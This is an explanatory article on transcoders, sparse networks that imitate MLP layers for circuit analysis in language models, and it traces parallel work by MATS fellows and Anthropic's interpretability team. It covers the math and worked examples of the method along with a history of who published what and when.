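# Transcoders: parallel work by MATS fellows and Anthropic's interpretability team

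## Sparse features, MLP layers and the two research groups

A transcoder is an auxiliary neural network that imitates one layer of a language model in a form that people can read. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies, step by step, how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Two groups worked on transcoders in the first half of 2024. One consisted of two fellows of MATS, a training programme for newcomers to AI safety research, and their mentor Neel Nanda. The other was the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. With their best existing tool, both groups could list what a layer's output contained but could not show how the layer had produced it.

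### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is small enough for experiments on modest hardware, uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation look like this:

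x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention carries information between positions in the text, for instance from a surname to a pronoun that refers back to it. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Leaving out constant terms, its formula is

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

The matrix W_in compares the incoming vector with one direction for each neuron, which gives each neuron a number. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. Each neuron then applies a nonlinear function σ to its number. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, W_out multiplies each neuron's output by a direction and adds the results together.

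Every step here except σ is linear, and linear steps are easy to trace. Suppose an early layer adds a vector v to the residual stream and a later component measures how far the stream points in direction w. Then v contributes the dot product v · w to that measurement, whatever else the stream contains (a rescaling step before each layer complicates this a little). Once σ is applied, the effect of v also depends on the other inputs. For example, a negative input to a ReLU neuron has no effect until some other input raises the total above zero.

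### Why neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. This makes it hard to understand the layer by noting what makes each neuron fire, though the approach works for some neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic's team, describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

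Their leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Each feature gets its own combination of neurons, but the combinations overlap, so a single neuron helps represent many features. The overlap does little harm as long as each feature is rarely active, because two features that share neurons, such as one for Korean text and one for Arabic text, will seldom be active at once.

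Anthropic's researchers tried to train models without superposition, going as far as models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and gives equal probability to three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The team concluded that it would have to leave the model unchanged and look for the features after training.

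### The sparse autoencoder

The instrument for that search is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second, much wider network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes in an activation vector x and tries to reproduce it using only a few active features at a time:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e · x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d · f(x) + b_d

The encoder W_e decides which features are active on this token and how strongly. Each column of the decoder W_d is the direction belonging to one feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each weighted by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises a loss with two parts, written here in the version that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave in April of that year:

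loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes total feature activity, where d_i is the decoder direction of feature i and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. In the 2023 paper, the team had prevented this by fixing all the lengths at one.

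Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and split those neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features. One of the features they examined closely fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokons on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron corresponds to this feature. Its direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining the neurons one at a time would have missed it. This is only one example, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose features that were easy to analyse.

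Researchers usually judge an SAE by two numbers, L0 and fidelity. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. It is a rough measure of readability, since a person can inspect twenty active features but can't practically inspect two thousand. Fidelity is how well the reconstruction preserves the effects of the original activations. Researchers measure it by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model's predictions become. Lowering L0 tends to lower fidelity, as Anthropic's April 2024 figures in the table illustrate. All these SAEs had 131,072 features and were trained on MLP activations. In the table, 100% means that the replacement did not worsen the model's predictions, and by the usual convention 0% means that it worsened them as much as switching the layer off.

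| λ | L0, one-layer model | Loss recovered | L0, four-layer model | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 98.3% | 264.0 | 96.8% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 96.4% | 69.9 | 92.9% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 91.4% | 26.5 | 88.4% |

The deeper model is harder to describe, since at every setting it needs more active features and still loses more. Neither number is fully reliable, though. Anthropic warns that L0 is unstable, and mentions cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the reconstruction error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. The same issue summarises Wes Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small, in which SAE reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions significantly more than random errors of the same size, so what an SAE leaves out is not just noise.

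### Why an SAE cannot trace a computation through an MLP layer

Interpretability researchers mostly want to go beyond listing features and find circuits, small sets of connected components or features that each account for a particular behaviour. To find a circuit, they need to know how the features in one layer produce the features in the next through the MLP layer between them.

Suppose a researcher has trained one SAE on the residual stream before the layer and another on the layer's output, and wants to know how strongly feature i on the near side drives feature j on the far side. For a small change in feature i, the answer is a sum over all the neurons in the layer:

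effect of i on j = Σ_n (in_n · d_i) × σ′(z_n) × (out_n · e_j)

Here in_n and out_n are the input and output directions of neuron n, d_i is the direction that feature i writes, and e_j is the direction to which feature j responds. All four are fixed weights. The middle factor depends on the prompt, because it is the slope of the nonlinearity at z_n, the total input to neuron n. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is one if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. A different prompt switches on a different set of neurons, which can change the size of the sum or even its sign.

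Dunefsky and colleagues stress that SAE features are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons, as superposition implies, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. A researcher therefore can't list the cases, as would be possible if each feature involved only a neuron or two. The researcher can either keep every neuron in the circuit, which makes it far too big to understand, or measure the effect on a given prompt and get a result that may hold only for that prompt.

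An example in the paper shows the drawback of the second option. A feature before the MLP layer represents Polish surnames, and an experiment on one prompt shows that it is important in activating a certain feature after the layer. The researcher still does not know whether English surnames would activate the later feature just as well, in which case it relates to surnames generally. The later feature might also stay inactive on other prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active. Running more prompts would narrow the possibilities but could never produce a general rule like the one v · w provides for the linear parts of the model. That would require an input-independent connection, meaning a connection strength between two features that follows from the weights alone and is the same for every prompt.

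Anthropic's team had the same concern. In April 2024 it reviewed a study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had trained SAEs throughout a 70-million-parameter model and assembled circuits from the features by measuring their effects on particular tasks. The circuits needed many features to reproduce the model's performance. Anthropic suggested this might be because SAEs represent activations sparsely but "may not be the sparsest way to represent computation". *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a transcoder as trained to predict a component's output from its input, so it models the computation directly.

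### MATS and Anthropic's interpretability team

MATS, whose initials then stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs early-career researchers with established ones for a few months. Candidates applied to a particular mentor, who reviewed the applications. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by its organisers Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, the programme took 63 of 429 applicants that winter and placed them with 20 mentors. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, ran his own selection process. He admitted 30 people to a month of remote training, which included *Towards Monosemanticity* in its reading and ended in a two-week research sprint in pairs. He then chose ten to continue, based mainly on their sprint work, and noted in a comment under the retrospective that most mentors had far fewer. The main phase ran in Berkeley from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Across the whole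 programme, the median scholar had about two hours a week of a mentor's time, and research managers held weekly check-ins. A separate organisation, AI Safety Support, paid stipends of $4,800 a month, while MATS covered housing, office space and computing costs. Scholars who wanted to continue into the extension phase from April to July were generally expected to find outside funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists the transcoder paper among the cohort's output, with Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski as the fellows.

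Anthropic's interpretability team was a permanent group inside a company that trains its own large models. In April 2024 Anthropic said the team had 17 people, after hiring ten during 2023, and guessed that the entire field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. The team publishes most of its papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It also publishes *Circuits Updates*, collections of short notes that came out monthly in early 2024. Some notes describe work the team expects to write up fully later, and others make points too minor for a paper. The team opened each issue from January to April by asking readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting". Such a note is good evidence that the team was working on an idea by a certain date, but much weaker evidence of how well the idea worked, because the team did not claim to have tested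 it to the standard of a paper.

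## How a transcoder works

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, whose neurons are hard to disentangle, with a network in which only a few hidden units are active on any one token. Researchers then trace connections between these units instead of between thousands of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes the full method, most of which requires no math more advanced than the dot product.

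### Architecture and training

A transcoder consists of two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP layer on one token, and z is the list of feature activations. Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder vector d_i, which is a column of W_dec. The dot product e_i · x measures how far x points in the encoder direction. The bias b_enc raises or lowers that number, and the ReLU sets the result to zero if it is negative. This gives the activation z_i. The transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the constant b_dec.

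If the input points far enough in one direction, a feature therefore adds a proportionate amount of another direction to the output. A neuron in the original layer has the same form. The transcoder is also an MLP with one hidden layer, but it is wider and sparser than the original. Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT-2 small, that is 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer.

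The sparsity comes from the training loss:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · ‖z‖₁

The squared term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's output. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations. The language model stays unchanged during training. It processes ordinary text (60 million tokens of web pages in the comparison with SAEs), and the training program takes the MLP layer's input and output vectors for each token. The program then adjusts the transcoder's weights and biases to lower the loss.

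An SAE has exactly the same architecture and the same sparsity penalty, but its squared term is ‖x − SAE(x)‖². Researchers can place an SAE on either side of an MLP layer, which gives three arrangements to keep apart:

| Network | Input | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP inputs | x | x |
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP(x) | MLP(x) |
| Transcoder | x | MLP(x) |

A transcoder differs from an SAE trained on MLP inputs only in its training target. This difference matters greatly for tracing circuits because a transcoder feature spans the layer, with its encoder vector before the nonlinearity and its decoder vector after it, whereas an SAE feature lies wholly on one side. Anthropic's team had described variants of this change in target in a January 2024 note. Later designs also change the architecture. Skip transcoders add a linear path from input to output, and cross-layer transcoders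 let one feature contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers.

### How much one feature contributes to another

Suppose a researcher has a transcoder for every MLP layer and wants to know why feature j in a later layer is active on some token. Its activation is

z_j = ReLU(e_j · x′ + b_j)

where x′ is the residual stream as it enters the later MLP layer. (The rescaling step before the layer comes in further on.) Since the feature is active, the ReLU has passed its input through unchanged. The bias b_j is the same on every prompt, so the researcher can set it aside. What is left to explain is e_j · x′.

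The residual stream is a running sum, so x′ equals the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, which gives

e_j · x′ = e_j · embedding + Σ e_j · attention outputs + Σ e_j · MLP outputs

Take one of the earlier MLP layers. If its transcoder is a good enough approximation, the researcher can put the transcoder's output in place of the layer's output. Apart from a constant, that output is a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

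e_j · MLP(x) ≈ e_j · TC(x) = Σ_i z_i × (d_i · e_j) + constant

Each term in the sum belongs to a single earlier feature. So

contribution of i to j = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation z_i depends on the prompt, but the dot product d_i · e_j is the same for every prompt because both vectors are fixed once training ends. This dot product is the input-independent connection that SAEs could not provide. If feature i's activation increases by one unit, the input to feature j rises by d_i · e_j, as long as everything else in the residual stream stays the same. The dot product measures only the direct route along the residual stream. Feature i may also affect feature j through attention or through features in the layers between, and those routes have to be traced separately.

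The standard way to trace a connection between SAE features through an ordinary MLP layer is input-times-gradient. Let z be the activation of a feature before the layer, z′ that of a feature after it, and y the activations of the layer between them. Then

attribution = z × ∂z′/∂z = z × (∂z′/∂y · ∂y/∂z)

Here both factors depend on the prompt, since ∂y/∂z contains the neurons' slopes. For example, a layer might have two ReLU neurons that the earlier feature feeds equally. Per unit of input, one neuron raises the later feature by 3 and the other lowers it by 2. When both neurons are active, the earlier feature's effect is +1 per unit. When only one is active, the effect is +3 or −2. Averaging over many prompts would give a single figure for the connection, but Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the average does not show how much the connection mattered on any particular prompt.

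The transcoder calculation is technically also a form of input-times-gradient, according to a footnote in the paper. The improvement comes from applying the same attribution method to a different network. In a transcoder, the nonlinearity acts on each feature separately and z_i already includes its effect, so the remaining factor is a constant.

### A worked example

Three dimensions are enough to show how the two factors can disagree. Let the later feature have the encoder vector (0.5, 1, 0). Two earlier features feed it. Feature A has the decoder vector (1, 2, 0) and feature B has (4, 0, 0). The connections are

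A: 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.5

B: 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.0

A has more influence than B, going by the weights alone. On a particular prompt, A might have an activation of 0.4 and B an activation of 3.

| Feature | Connection | Activation on this prompt | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 3 | 6.0 |

On this prompt, B contributes six times as much as A. Ranking features by contribution can give a different order from ranking them by connection, because the connection measures a feature's effect per unit of activation, while the contribution also depends on how active the feature was. A researcher who looked only at this prompt might dismiss A, but A could be the main reason the later feature fires on another prompt where B is inactive.

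Ranking features by their weights has another problem, because the ReLU lets a feature's weights be rescaled without changing the function the transcoder computes. Doubling B's decoder vector to (8, 0, 0) and halving its encoder vector and bias lowers B's activation on the prompt from 3 to 1.5 but leaves its output the same. B's contribution is still 6.0, but its connection is now 4.0, which puts it ahead of A. Connection strengths, unlike contributions, are therefore comparable only under some convention about the lengths of the vectors, such as the unit length that Bricken and colleagues imposed on their SAE decoders.

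In practice, a researcher computes a later feature's connections to a whole earlier layer at once, by multiplying the later feature's encoder vector by the transpose of the earlier decoder matrix, W_decᵀ · e_j. The result is a list with one connection for every earlier feature, which the fellows called the pullback of the later feature. In GPT-2 small the list has 24,576 entries, many of which can be sizeable. Multiplying each entry by the earlier feature's activation on a given prompt gives that feature's contribution. All but a few of the contributions are zero, because the activations are zero.

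### De-embeddings

The same calculation works for the tokens themselves. A language model starts by looking up each token's vector in an embedding matrix W_E. The dot product of a token's embedding with a feature's encoder vector gives the token's direct contribution to the feature, and

W_Eᵀ · e_j

gives that number for every token in the vocabulary, of which GPT-2 small has more than 50,000. Dunefsky and colleagues call the result a de-embedding. The researcher sorts it and reads the tokens at the top. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. All are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones, so the feature probably fires on Polish surnames.

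Researchers usually interpret a feature by running a large amount of text through the model and collecting the passages on which the feature is most active. A de-embedding requires no text and covers the entire vocabulary, including tokens that a sample of text might not contain. It is most informative for features in the first layer, where the embedding has changed little. A feature in a later layer depends mainly on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, which its own de-embedding leaves out. For such a feature, researchers can use the pullback to find the first-layer features most strongly connected to it, then look at those features' de-embeddings.

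### Attention and LayerNorm

So far every contribution has stayed on one token. Many features depend on earlier words, and that information arrives through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently. The output of one head on token t is a weighted sum over the source tokens s:

head output at t = Σ_s score(t, s) × W_OV · x_s

The score determines how much the head takes from each source token, and the head calculates it from the contents of both tokens. The matrix W_OV, which is fixed, determines what the head copies. To find what source token s contributes to feature j, the researcher takes the dot product with e_j and moves the matrix to the other side:

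contribution of s to j = score(t, s) × (W_OVᵀ · e_j) · x_s

The vector W_OVᵀ · e_j acts like an encoder vector at the source token. Its direction, if present there, would activate feature j through this head. A researcher can de-embed the vector to see which tokens would have the greatest effect through the head, or take its dot product with earlier decoder vectors to see which features would.

In the same example, suppose a head's W_OV swaps the first two coordinates and leaves the third alone. The later feature's encoder vector (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5, 0) at the source token. Through this head, feature A has a connection of 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 and feature B has one of 4.0. If the attention score is 0.5 and the activations at the source token are again 0.4 and 3, A contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.4 and B contributes 0.5 × 3 × 4.0 = 6.0.

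This method treats the attention score as fixed. In the real model, the score also depends on what is in the residual stream, so a feature can influence j by making the head attend to a certain token, even if the head copies nothing of that feature. Dunefsky and colleagues follow an established practice in leaving out these highly nonlinear effects, and they argue that knowing what a head copies is very informative even without knowing why it attended where it did. But the omission matters for behaviours that depend on picking out the right earlier word, because the method can trace the information that came from the word but not how the head selected it.

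The other complication is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before every attention and MLP layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides the result by a measure of its size. The subtraction is linear, but the division is not, because the size depends on everything in the stream. If one component adds a large vector, the division shrinks the contributions of all the others. Transcoders take their input after this step, but features in earlier layers write to the stream before it, so the calculation has to account for LayerNorm. Dunefsky and colleagues measure how much LayerNorm changes the length of the vector on the prompt in question, and treat that ratio as a constant.

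Some evidence suggests that this is reasonable. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) computed the direction of each feature vector in a set with and without the gradient of LayerNorm. The two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 would mean no difference. They also note that the gradient depends on the length of the incoming vector, so the scale can vary from prompt to prompt even though the direction hardly does. This slightly weakens the claim that connections between features are the same for every prompt, since they can differ by a common factor. The factor doesn't affect comparisons between features that feed the same later feature directly on the same token. With a factor of 0.5, the contributions of A and B in the example become 0.5 and 3.0, and B's is still six times as large.

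The assumption is probably weakest for components that make up a large part of the stream. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* tested a related linear approximation on GPT-2 small by copying activations from one prompt into another and comparing the real effect on the output with the effect predicted from the gradient. The prediction was good for single attention heads and most whole layers, but poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream as a whole. Nanda attributes the poor predictions partly to LayerNorm, because the approximation requires a change to be small relative to the rest of the stream. A single transcoder feature is usually a small part of the stream, though less reliably so in the first layers, where few components have written to it yet.

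Researchers can also change the model to make the assumption true. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes models fine-tuned to work with a constant average in place of the varying scale. In these models, each component's direct effect on the output can be calculated exactly. Attribution patching, the approximation that Nanda had tested, did not become more accurate, which suggests that most of its error comes from other nonlinearities.

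### Searching for a circuit

With these pieces, a researcher can trace a feature back one step. Tracing a circuit takes several steps, and the number of possible routes grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so with a 100-token prompt, a single step back from the last token involves up to 14,400 combinations of head and source token, plus all the active transcoder features. Each of these has its own set of possible causes.

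Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search, meaning one that keeps the most promising options at each step and discards the rest. It runs on one prompt and works backwards from the feature of interest:

1. Compute the contributions of all earlier transcoder features, of all earlier attention heads at every source token, and of the token's embedding.
2. Keep the N largest. Each is the beginning of a path.
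3. For each path, work out a new vector that stands for what its earliest component responds to, weighted by that component's effect on the final feature.
4. Repeat the calculation with the new vectors, and again keep only the N best paths.
5. Stop after a chosen number of rounds and merge the paths into one graph, adding up the contributions where several paths share a connection.

The new vector in step 3 lets the search continue through an MLP layer. For a transcoder feature, it is the feature's encoder vector multiplied by the feature's connection to the current target. Feature B in the example has a connection of 2.0, so if its encoder vector is (1, 0, 1), the new vector is (2, 0, 2). Suppose a still earlier feature C has the decoder vector (1, 0, 0.5) and an activation of 1.2. Its contribution along this path is 1.2 × (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 3.6, so C accounts for 3.6 of B's contribution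 of 6.0. For an attention head, the new vector is the current one multiplied by W_OVᵀ and the attention score.

The search can miss important contributions because it drops any route that looks unimportant at its first step, along with everything that feeds into it. It can also discard many small contributions that add up to a large one. The published version ranks contributions by their signed value, so it favours features that help activate the target over those that suppress it. If a feature fires in most contexts and stays silent only when something inhibits it, the graph may leave out the inhibition, which is the more interesting part of the explanation.

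A transcoder never matches its layer perfectly, but its error on a given token can be measured as the vector MLP(x) − TC(x). The dot product of this vector with e_j is the amount of the later feature's input that the transcoder fails to explain. Following earlier work on SAE circuits by Samuel Marks and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues add error nodes, which stand for the transcoder's error and for the paths that the search discarded. Once these nodes and the constant bias terms are in the graph, the contributions entering each node add up to its value. An error node has no interpretation, but a large one indicates that the rest of the graph explains only part of the model's computation.

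### Exact results about an approximate network

If the transcoders replace the MLP layers, and the attention scores and LayerNorm scales stay at their measured values, the formula for contributions is exact, and the later feature's input equals the sum of those products plus the constants. Researchers can then read from the weights whether feature i feeds feature j directly in the replacement, without running an experiment. In the earlier example, a test on one prompt could not settle whether a feature that responded to Polish surnames would also respond to English ones. With a transcoder, the researcher can look up both connections.

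The researcher learns a fact about the transcoder this way, and it applies to the language model only to the extent that the transcoder resembles the layer it replaced. Replacing MLP(x) with TC(x) in the derivation assumes this resemblance. Training gives limited support for the assumption because the loss compares only outputs, on average, over a sample of ordinary text. The two networks may give different outputs on unusual inputs, where a connection that holds "for every prompt" in the transcoder could be wrong about the model.

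A transcoder could match the original layer's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. For example, one program might multiply two numbers while another looks up the answer in a table. Their answers would be identical within the table's range, but a correct description of the second program would be false of the first. This is a practical concern for transcoders because the sparsity penalty steers training towards a solution with few active features, whether or not the original layer works that way. Whether a replacement takes the same steps as the original is the question of mechanistic faithfulness, and answering it requires evidence beyond the algebra.

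## Who published what, when, and whom they credited

Turning an SAE into a transcoder requires changing only the training target, and several researchers tried it in the months after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. Others had trained transcoders before the MATS fellows did, and Anthropic was not the first to mention one in public. The earlier experiments had little influence, mainly because nobody running them had found a reason to prefer transcoders to SAEs.

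### MLP stretchers and sparse distillation

The earliest public description of a transcoder, under the name "MLP stretcher", is in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (Marks and Mueller, 2023). Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller needed SAEs for another project in late 2023, so they trained some on Pythia-70m, a small six-layer model, and released them with the training code. The MLP stretcher was an experimental option in that code. The fellows later took their error nodes from Marks's study of SAE circuits.

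The reasoning was that features might be the neurons of a sufficiently large model. A layer with 1,024 neurons could be a compressed version of a much wider layer in which every neuron has a single meaning, and training a wide, sparse imitation might recover that wider layer. Marks credited the suggestion to Max Li. Marks and Mueller found the trained stretchers "decent" but decided not to pursue them, and Marks asked anyone who took up the idea to get in touch once they had preliminary results.

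Their post was online by 21 December 2023, when another post linked to it. Marks edited it in February 2024 to correct some figures and point to better SAEs, so not every line dates from December. He probably didn't add the stretchers in that edit, since his note on it mentions only the SAEs, and later papers also date the idea to 2023.

Slava Chalnev made a second attempt in the post *Sparse MLP Distillation*. The post builds on code that Nanda wrote to replicate Anthropic's SAEs, so it is later than *Towards Monosemanticity* and probably dates from the winter of 2023–24. Unlike Li, Chalnev was motivated by the concern that an SAE trained on a layer's activations may pick up patterns that play no part in what the layer does. Chalnev wanted to "refactor" the layer, as a programmer rewrites code without changing what it does, and reasoned that two MLPs with the same inputs and outputs probably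 use the same features. The experiment used a two-layer model trained on children's stories, and Chalnev concluded that an ordinary SAE did better. Noa Nabeshima, who had already trained similar networks on a four-layer model, disagreed in a comment and suggested that Chalnev's sparsity penalty was too weak.

These researchers judged the new network as a way to find features, which is what SAEs are for. To be worth the trouble, it had to produce better features than an SAE, and neither Marks and Mueller nor Chalnev thought it did. Chalnev also saw a disadvantage in treating each MLP layer separately, because a feature might be spread over several consecutive layers. An SAE on the residual stream could pick up such a feature once the layers had finished building it, but Chalnev saw no clear way for sparse distillation to do so. Neither post discusses what a researcher could learn by connecting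 one layer's features to another's.

### Anthropic's note of January 2024

Anthropic's team had thought about those connections. The January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* contains a short note, "Predicting Future Activations", by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. In Anthropic's note, Templeton and colleagues suggest training a sparse network to predict activations at a later point in the model than its input, so that it approximates part of the model's computation. They had been experimenting with three versions:

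1. The network predicts the outputs of an MLP layer's neurons from the neurons' inputs.
2. The network predicts the output of the whole MLP layer from the residual stream that enters it.
3. The network predicts the output of an attention layer from the residual stream that enters it.

The second version is the transcoder. The first replaces only the nonlinear step in the middle of the layer and leaves the matrices W_in and W_out in place. This still allows input-independent connections, because both matrices are linear. A feature with encoder vector e_j compares e_j with W_in · x, which amounts to comparing W_inᵀ · e_j with x. A feature with decoder vector d_i adds W_out · d_i to the residual stream. The connection from feature i in an earlier layer to feature j in a later one is therefore

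(W_out · d_i) · (W_inᵀ · e_j)

where W_out belongs to the earlier layer and W_in to the later one. In the second version, this simplifies to d_i · e_j. The second version also has less to predict. In GPT-2 small, for instance, it would have to match the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, while the first version would have to match the activity of all 3,072 neurons, including activity that W_out cancels out.

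Templeton and colleagues reported that both MLP versions produced interpretable features, though they could not yet confidently say whether these were better or worse than SAE features. They saw a major benefit for circuit analysis, because the sparse network's weights combine directly with the residual stream on both sides of the nonlinearity. They noted that this would extend the linear analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an earlier paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, to circuits that include MLP features. The input-independent connections that the fellows later used follow from this argument, although Templeton and colleagues gave no formula for them.

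The attention version was still in its very early stages. The team was using a wide attention block and did not know how best to make it sparse.

The note is good evidence that Anthropic had trained transcoders by January 2024 and understood their main advantage. It does not identify the models used or give any measurements, so outside readers could not tell how well the transcoders worked. They also could not tell whether the team would continue the work, since the issue did not say which of its notes would lead to papers. The issue also lists open problems that the team hoped outside researchers would take up, and transcoders are not among them.

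### The fellows' post and paper

The fellows published their results on 30 April 2024 in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). They introduce the transcoder as an "occasionally-discussed" variant of the SAE and credit the earlier discussion to Marks and to Templeton and colleagues. They list their own contributions as training a set of transcoders on GPT-2 small, analysing in detail how these compared with SAEs and how useful they were for circuits, and releasing the transcoders and code.

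The fellows also claim to be the first to present a method for using transcoders in circuit analysis "in this way". Templeton and colleagues had already published the general idea that transcoders make circuits easier to trace, but the fellows were the first to turn it into a procedure that others could follow.

The difference between the two publications is clearest in what each gave readers to check. The table compares them with the two earlier attempts.

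| Work | Public by | Model | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Mueller | 21 December 2023 | Not stated for the stretchers | Training code and a brief verdict |
| *Sparse MLP Distillation* | Probably winter 2023–24 | Two-layer story model | Measurements, feature ratings and code |
| Anthropic | January 2024 | Not stated | A description and tentative findings |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | 30 April 2024 | GPT-2 small | Measurements, case studies, code and 12 trained transcoders |

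In the comments under the fellows' post, someone from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, announced pages for about 22,000 features from the layer-8 transcoder. Another reader had repackaged the released code to make it easier to install.

The post states who did what. Dunefsky worked out the mathematics of the circuit analysis, wrote the code, and ran the experiments and case studies. Chlenski trained the twelve transcoders, searched for good training settings, and joined discussions of the circuit methods. Nanda supervised and came up with the initial idea of applying transcoders to reverse-engineer features. The wording credits him with an application of transcoders, which implies that he already knew of them from elsewhere.

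Seven weeks later, on 17 June, the fellows and Nanda submitted the paper version, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted it for its 2024 meeting, and a revised version followed on 6 November.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives less credit to earlier work than the post does. It describes transcoders as "proposed, but not explored" by Templeton and colleagues and "Li et al.", which apparently refers to the work on stretchers that lists Max Li first. Taken literally, the phrase is wrong, because Marks and Mueller trained stretchers and looked at the results, and Anthropic's team trained two kinds of MLP network and found interpretable features in both. The phrase is fair if "explored" means evaluated in public, since neither group had published a measurement. But someone who read only the paper would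 probably conclude that the fellows were the first to train a transcoder.

### Where the name came from

Dunefsky and colleagues had heard the word "transcoder" through what they call the "MATS grapevine" and did not know who coined it. It did not come from either of the groups they cited. According to a footnote in the post, Marks called the networks "input-output SAEs" (they have also been called "MLP stretchers"), and Anthropic's team called the approach "predicting future activations".

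A comment under the post shows that interpretability researchers were already using the word "transcoder", with at least one other meaning, before the fellows' post gave it the present one. The commenter had worked with Chris Mathwin and Dennis Akar on gated attention blocks, which they described as a kind of transcoder adapted for attention. They linked to an earlier use of "transcoder" for something similar but substantially different, and explained that someone called Lucius had pointed out problems with that version. Trying to fix those problems had helped to get the commenter's group interested in the kind that the fellows trained. It is unknown whether the fellows' usage comes from the earlier one.

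The post describes transcoders as going from "pre-MLP" to "post-MLP" activations. One commenter assumed this meant the values just before and just after the neurons' nonlinearity, which would have been the first of Anthropic's three versions. The commenter realised from the code that the fellows had trained the second version, and asked them to reword the sentence.

The name matters for priority because it suggests how the idea spread, but it is only weak evidence of a separate origin. If the fellows had first read about transcoders in Anthropic's January note, they would have had no reason to use a different word. They had evidently heard people at MATS talk about such networks, perhaps before reading either of the sources they cite. But those people could have got the idea from Marks or from Anthropic.

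### How far the work overlapped in time

Anthropic's note came out between 90 and 120 days before the fellows' post, depending on which day in January it was published. This gap is a poor measure of who started first, because the two groups published at different stages of research. Templeton and colleagues described unfinished experiments, whereas the fellows waited until they had trained a transcoder for every layer, compared transcoders with SAEs and analyzed several circuits. If the fellows had posted a short note as soon as their first transcoder produced readable features, the gap would have been smaller. Anthropic's lead could also have been longer than the gap between publications, since Templeton and colleagues did not say whether they began experimenting a few weeks before the note or much earlier in 2023.

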